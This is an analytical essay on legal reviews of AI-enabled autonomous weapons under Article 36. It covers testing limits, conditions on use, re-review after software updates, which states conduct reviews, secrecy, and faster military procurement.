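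An enemy can also hack the system or change how things look to it. Buchan's example is a school bus altered so that the system takes it for a military transport. The figure of 3,000 trials does not cover such attacks because it is based on the assumption that errors occur at a steady rate, whereas an adversary looks for a disguise that works and uses it repeatedly. Security tests in which a friendly team tries to fool the weapon would give the reviewer better evidence, although failing to find a weakness doesn't prove there isn't one.

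Systems that keep learning after deployment are the hardest case, because they may stop behaving as they did in testing. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that armies almost certainly could not test such weapons adequately, and that deploying them would be illegal. One of their reasons is that nobody could ensure that the use of such a weapon would never be unlawful, which they think Article 36 requires. They misread the article, which only requires a state to determine when use would be unlawful.

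Their other, stronger reason is that a weapon that changes unpredictably may be indiscriminate by nature. But this depends on what the weapon can learn. Its users still control what it attacks if it only gets better at hitting a moving vehicle that a human has chosen, but they may not if it can change how it identifies military vehicles. To approve a weapon that can do that, a reviewer would have to anticipate everything it could learn before the next review, which is realistic only if engineers tightly limit its learning. The simplest limit is to switch off learning in the field and send out new versions after testing them.

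### Conditions on use

Conditional approval can deal with some of these problems. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that selects and engages targets using preset criteria. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it travels slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at speed, on rough ground or in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist so that they deploy it only where it performs well. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider this power to restrict use one of the main reasons reviews matter, because it lets a state rule out situations in which a weapon cannot comply "predictably and reliably".

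Conditions like these greatly reduce the problem of unrepresentative data because they keep the machine in places like those where engineers tested it, but they do little about a disguised bus. They also depend on somebody noticing when circumstances change. If a storm begins an hour into a patrol, a checklist the commander completed before departure does not help. Building the limit into the vehicle would be safer, for example by locking the gun above a certain speed or when the sensors detect heavy rain.

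When technical experts cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan would have the reviewer impose stricter conditions. The army might have to use the system only for defence, only in stable and predictable environments, or only under direct human control. If none of these conditions is possible or sufficient, the reviewer may have to reject the system. This is a coherent answer to the doubts about premise 4, but a weapon under direct human control at all times no longer does what the army wanted autonomy for, and the government that ordered it will not welcome that condition.

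So premise 4 is true of some AI systems in some settings. A competent reviewer can predict quite a lot about a weapon that doesn't learn in the field, has a narrow task and operates in surroundings like those of its tests, but much less about one that searches a city for people to attack.

### When a changed system needs a new review

Goussac and Liivoja compare acquiring some AI systems to buying a service rather than goods, because the supplier keeps changing the systems to maintain or improve safety and performance. A single review before purchase may therefore soon describe a version no longer in use.

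Buchan, like McClelland, thinks a new review is needed only after a material change, such as modifying software that defends an army's own networks so that the software can pursue attackers into their networks. Buchan rejects continuous review of AI systems throughout their lives. By contrast, Australia's 2024 guide to weapons reviews, which Buchan quotes, extends the review of autonomous weapons from their inception to their use in service. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders had argued for a life-cycle approach in 2023.

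Copeland's version has three stages. Lawyers first tell the weapon's designers what the state's obligations are, then determine whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in an armed conflict, and afterwards monitor whether it remains lawful. When Copeland described this in March 2024, the Australian Defence Force had put the functional step into its revised guide and planned to test it for one to two years.

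The two sides are closer than they appear. A change in a weapon's weight is obvious, but a small change to a neural network may alter its behaviour in ways that only testing reveals. Even under Buchan's rule, an army therefore has to monitor its AI systems to know whether a change is material. The rule spares it a full legal assessment after every update, which seems reasonable if the tests show no relevant difference. Vestner and Borgesano suggest borrowing a similar rule from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under the manual, "significant changes" to a cyber weapon require a new review, while minor ones that do not affect its operational effects do not. They concede that the boundary is hard to draw in practice. The word "significantly" in the GGE's rolling text of December 2025 raised the same difficulty.

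War can make software updates urgent. McKee and Colclough report on a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks, and engineers need to update the software, sometimes within hours. The original failure is mainly a military problem, since the weapons only fail to attack lawful targets, but the update may create a legal problem. If engineers retrain the software to recognise tanks by looser criteria, it could also identify a farm vehicle carrying tyres as a tank.

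Under US Army rules, when soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion no longer applies and a central office must issue a new one. McKee and Colclough call this office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with the pace of innovation seen in Ukraine. They suggest letting lawyers in combat units do preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve a basic system and leaving modifications to the regional command. They also propose a board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to sort them, and a clearer rule on when retraining an AI system counts as a substantial change.

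These proposals would save time, but they move the decision away from the people best able to make it. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will have the technical knowledge, or access to the right experts, to review complex AI. A lawyer who has only a few hours also can't wait for another 3,000 field trials. As a compromise, the original reviewer could decide which updates commanders may approve in the field. For example, the reviewer could let them approve retraining that passes a fixed set of tests and doesn't add new kinds of target, and require all other updates to go back to headquarters.

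## Which states carry out reviews and what outsiders can check

Reviews protect nobody if governments never ask for them or ignore the results, even when reviewers can predict exactly what a weapon will do. The argument for relying on reviews therefore depends on premise 5, that states carry out reviews and obey the results.

### How many states review weapons

More than 170 states have taken on the duty by joining the Protocol. In July 2019 The Strategist reported that fewer than 20 states were known to conduct reviews, and that Australia and New Zealand were the only known ones in the Asia-Pacific region. Buchan was still using the figure in 2026. The report of an April 2024 expert meeting in Sydney, excerpted in *Weapons* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024), called the practice "far from universal".

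The count covers only states whose reviews outsiders know about. A single official can conduct a review without anyone abroad knowing, so Buchan says only that many parties "(probably)" fail in their duty. Still, it is unlikely that 150 governments are complying without outsiders knowing. Boulanin wrote in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015) that the vast majority of states had no review procedure and would have to build one from scratch.

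Even states that review weapons were often slow to organise their reviews. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, based on their answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Germany joined the Protocol in 1991 but did not set up its permanent review group until 2015. Before then, it used another format. Switzerland did not review weapons systematically until 2007.

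The gap in reviews probably looks worse if you count states rather than weapons, because the states known to conduct reviews include large arms producers such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. But countries that buy weapons from them still have to conduct their own reviews.

Russia and China have both joined the Protocol, so Article 36 applies to their AI weapons. Neither is among the nine states in the compendium or the eight that sent experts to Sydney in 2024. The compendium is a voluntary survey and Sydney was a meeting of like-minded states, so a government missing from both may still carry out reviews. But outsiders can't learn from either source who reviews Russian and Chinese weapons, or when. Belgium, by comparison, has published such an account. The two sources therefore provide no evidence for premise 5 in the case of two of the world's largest armed forces.

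### States outside the Protocol

Buchan finds that the United States and Israel are the only states outside the Protocol known to review weapons. The United States does so as policy, and it told the GGE that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". In 2016 Israel praised reviews as the best way to ensure that weapons are lawful, but it has not accepted a duty to conduct them either. A policy can protect civilians as well as a treaty while it lasts, but a government can drop it without breaking a promise to anyone, and other states would have weaker grounds to object.

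Some lawyers argue that Article 36 has become customary law, which would also bind states that have not joined the treaty. This is hard to prove when most states have joined, because they may only be doing what the treaty requires, and few states remain outside it to show what they would do without that obligation. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. International courts have sometimes avoided the problem by treating very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom. Buchan adds that the case is stronger when successive treaties contain the same rule, but the earlier treaty he cites, the St Petersburg Declaration, contains no such rule and so does not strengthen the case in this way.

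For now the argument for a customary rule fails, partly because of two other problems that Buchan himself sees. Most parties don't seem to do what the rule would require, and the views of non-parties, which carry special weight here, count against it. Türkiye added to the second problem in September 2026 by refusing to accept such a rule.

A better argument starts from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have all joined the conventions. The ICRC said in 2019 that the duty to review weapons also follows from this article. Buchan partly agrees, arguing that a state has to keep its forces from fielding a weapon they could never use lawfully, and that it can hardly do so without checking.

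But this argument supports a smaller duty than the one in Article 36. A state could wait until just before fielding the weapon, which is a particular problem for AI because a flaw in the training data may be expensive to fix by then. The state would need to check only IHL, not its other legal obligations. Because Article 36 prescribes no procedure, a government could also claim that ordinary advice from military lawyers is enough.

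### Who reviews, and who can stop a purchase

Published procedures differ a good deal in who makes the final decision. The table draws on Boulanin and Verbruggen and, for the British procedure, on the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). Some details may have changed since.

| State | Who reviews | When | Effect of the finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium | Six-member defence ministry committee, including a doctor | As early as possible in a study or purchase | Advisory, but the armed forces usually follow it |
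| Germany | Steering group under ministry lawyers | Earliest possible stage, sometimes in phases | Binding unless someone overrules it |
| Netherlands | Working group, then a commission under the Chief of Defence | When a service asks to buy a weapon | Minister decides, and the decision binds the forces |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | As soon as a weapon is under consideration | Binding, with no appeal |
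| Sweden | Expert delegation outside the government | On request, preferably early | Advisory; the requesting authority can appeal |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence think tank | On funding a capability, on committing to buy, and on entry into service | Formal legal advice |
| United States | Authorised lawyers in each service | No fixed stage across the department | Legal opinion; the lawyer alone generally can't impose conditions |

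The compendium does not cover Australia, whose 2024 guide takes the life-cycle approach.

Sweden's reviewers are the most independent of these. The government appoints the delegation, which then works as a separate authority, but it can only advise. New Zealand's reviewers have the most power, since the director can stop a weapon outright, but the director works inside the defence force that wants it. In the Netherlands, the head of the defence materiel organisation sits on the reviewing commission. The commission decides by consensus, so the people responsible for equipment must agree to a rejection and the lawyers must agree to an approval.

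The British procedure has some useful internal checks. The reviewers work outside the command chains of the navy, army and air force. The lead reviewer sends a draft to the procurement team to confirm the technical facts, and a second lawyer must sign the advice. Decisions that a piece of equipment needs no review are also recorded. The ministry's list of things that need review includes software for processing target data, so an AI decision-support system that proposes targets should be reviewed.

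The United States has two layers of weapons review, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). Directive 5000.01 requires a law of war review of every weapon. For certain autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to decide, before development and again before fielding, whether the weapon satisfies Pentagon policy. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that lawyers conducting the legal review apply the specific bans and general rules on weapons but usually leave the law of targeting to be applied in each operation. When they do, the legal review of an autonomous weapon omits much of what Copeland's functional review would test.

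Directive 3000.09 fills part of this gap. It requires tests of hardware and software, and it requires controls "readily understandable to trained operators", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). But a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In late September, Wood and Hamilton still described the directive's policy review as a requirement. Weakening the policy review would not abolish the legal review, which has its own directive. But both reviews use the same test evidence, so lawyers could have less of it.

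### What reviews have changed

Reviews do lead to restrictions. The Belgian committee used studies of how less-lethal projectiles strike the human body. It suggested lawful ways to use the projectiles and recommended guidelines that included safety distances. By 2017, very few weapons or ammunition types had passed review in the Netherlands without conditions or restrictions. These conditions bind the Dutch armed forces through operating instructions or orders from the Chief of Defence.

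Rejections are harder for outsiders to see. Dutch reviewers warn a military service early if they are likely to reject a weapon, so that the service can withdraw the request or propose something else. A review can therefore stop a weapon without producing a formal rejection. A low number of recorded rejections could mean that reviewers approve nearly everything, or that services drop doubtful projects before a formal decision.

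All of this evidence comes from the reviewing authorities. It supports premise 5 for a small group of states with established procedures, at least for conventional weapons, but it is much weaker on what happens when lawyers object to an AI system that a government badly wants.

### The problem of secrecy

If an autonomous drone destroys a bus full of civilians, outsiders in most countries can't find out whether anyone reviewed the drone, whether a reviewer approved it for use in cities, or whether a commander ignored a condition of the approval. The United States classifies its reviews, which contain company data as well as military secrets. Belgium doesn't classify them but restricts access to officials who need them. Sweden and New Zealand are more open because the public can request official documents, though Sweden excludes classified ones.

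Article 36 doesn't require states to send their reviews to an international body, so outsiders usually can't turn to one. Boulanin describes reviews as having no international oversight and no established standards. The reviewer usually works for the ministry that wants the weapon, and an adverse finding may upset colleagues or delay an expensive programme. Outsiders can't tell if a reviewer gives in to this pressure, though the pressure doesn't make military lawyers dishonest. A careless review can go unnoticed for the same reason, and a state's failure to conduct a review may come to light only after an attack goes wrong, if at all.

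Governments reply that openness would help their enemies. The UK Ministry of Defence says that national security will always limit openness, because reviews deal with classified information about how weapons perform. That is a good reason to withhold the range at which a sensor fails, but a poor one to withhold how many reviews a state conducts each year or how many ended in conditions. Sweden told SIPRI that it conducts two or three a year, and an enemy could probably do little with that figure. Security also doesn't rule out oversight by people with clearance, such as judges or members of a parliamentary committee.

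Goussac and Liivoja recommend in their Lieber Institute article that states be open about their review procedures, which is possible even when the results stay secret. This openness lets outsiders find gaps in a policy and press for changes. The compendium, for example, shows that American policy contains no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare. Legislators can also ask about procedure. Senator Gallego's office published questions to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, including how an updated Directive 3000.09 would prevent autonomous systems from harming American troops. But outsiders can't tell from a published procedure whether officials followed it in a particular case. Britain requires two lawyers to sign each review, for example, but outsiders have to trust the ministry to apply that rule.

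The third reply is that states are learning from one another. Australia convened government and outside experts in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024. For the first meeting, researchers drew principles from states' submissions to the GGE, and the participants expanded them into 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice", according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*. The second meeting covered the security of autonomous weapons, the role of industry and information sharing, among other subjects. Australia submitted a paper on the meetings to the GGE in August 2024, and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists it among the group's documents. At a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, officials again presented their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

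Six researchers, including Copeland, Goussac and Liivoja, turned this work into a longer guide, *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, which Goussac and Liivoja described in 2025 as forthcoming. Sanders and Copeland, who support reviews, had conceded in 2020 that the lack of standard methods made reviews less useful. Such a guide could help with this problem, and a shared standard would also give outsiders something to compare published procedures with.

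The meetings have done less for states that don't conduct reviews. Of the eight states that sent experts to Sydney in 2024, all but Singapore were already on record as reviewing weapons. Participants share information voluntarily, and they learn about one another's methods without inspecting one another's decisions. The meetings can help good reviewers improve, but nobody can learn from them whether a particular government reviewed a particular drone.

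### Faster purchases and company data

Governments want military AI quickly, and the United States is changing how it buys and builds weapons to get it. Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Later that month, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, partly to deal with an acquisition system that lags behind technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). In November, Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, described a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons.

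Speeding up purchases doesn't have to weaken legal reviews, and several states have a fast route for urgent cases. British lawyers can give advice orally and follow it with a full written version. In Belgium, legal advisers can step in when the committee can't meet in time, for instance when troops abroad need to use another country's ammunition. These arrangements work for occasional emergencies involving fairly simple weapons. If most AI purchases become urgent, short reviews will become normal for the systems that most need long tests.

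Frequent updates make this worse. Wood and Hamilton note that the tests a review requires can take longer than a company needs to build its next version. If the review starts only when a system is ready to deploy, a fault found then may also force engineers to redo every version built on top of it. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to advise during development if the company wants it. This should catch some problems while they are easy to fix. It would not improve outside scrutiny, though, and an adviser who helped design a system should not later approve it.

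Companies also hold much of the evidence. Goussac and Liivoja note that a manufacturer may have extensive performance data that a reviewer could use, but contracts and proprietary claims can hinder sharing it. Under the Dutch procedure, the commission can partly get around this by setting requirements for the producer's tests or turning to a scientific institute. At the least, its reviewers check the manufacturer's data against open sources. They never accept a company's assurance that its weapon is lawful, though they may give weight to another government's assessment if that government explains its reasons.

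Dutch reviewers don't usually treat a weapon's reliability as part of the legal review, because the procurement process already tests it, mainly for the safety of the troops. That division makes sense for a rifle that might jam, but an AI system that selects targets may fail by attacking the wrong vehicle, and a test designed to protect the crew may not measure that. The reviewer therefore needs a say in the tests. The best time to ask for error rates, records of failed trials and access to later versions is before the contract is signed, when the buyer has the most leverage.
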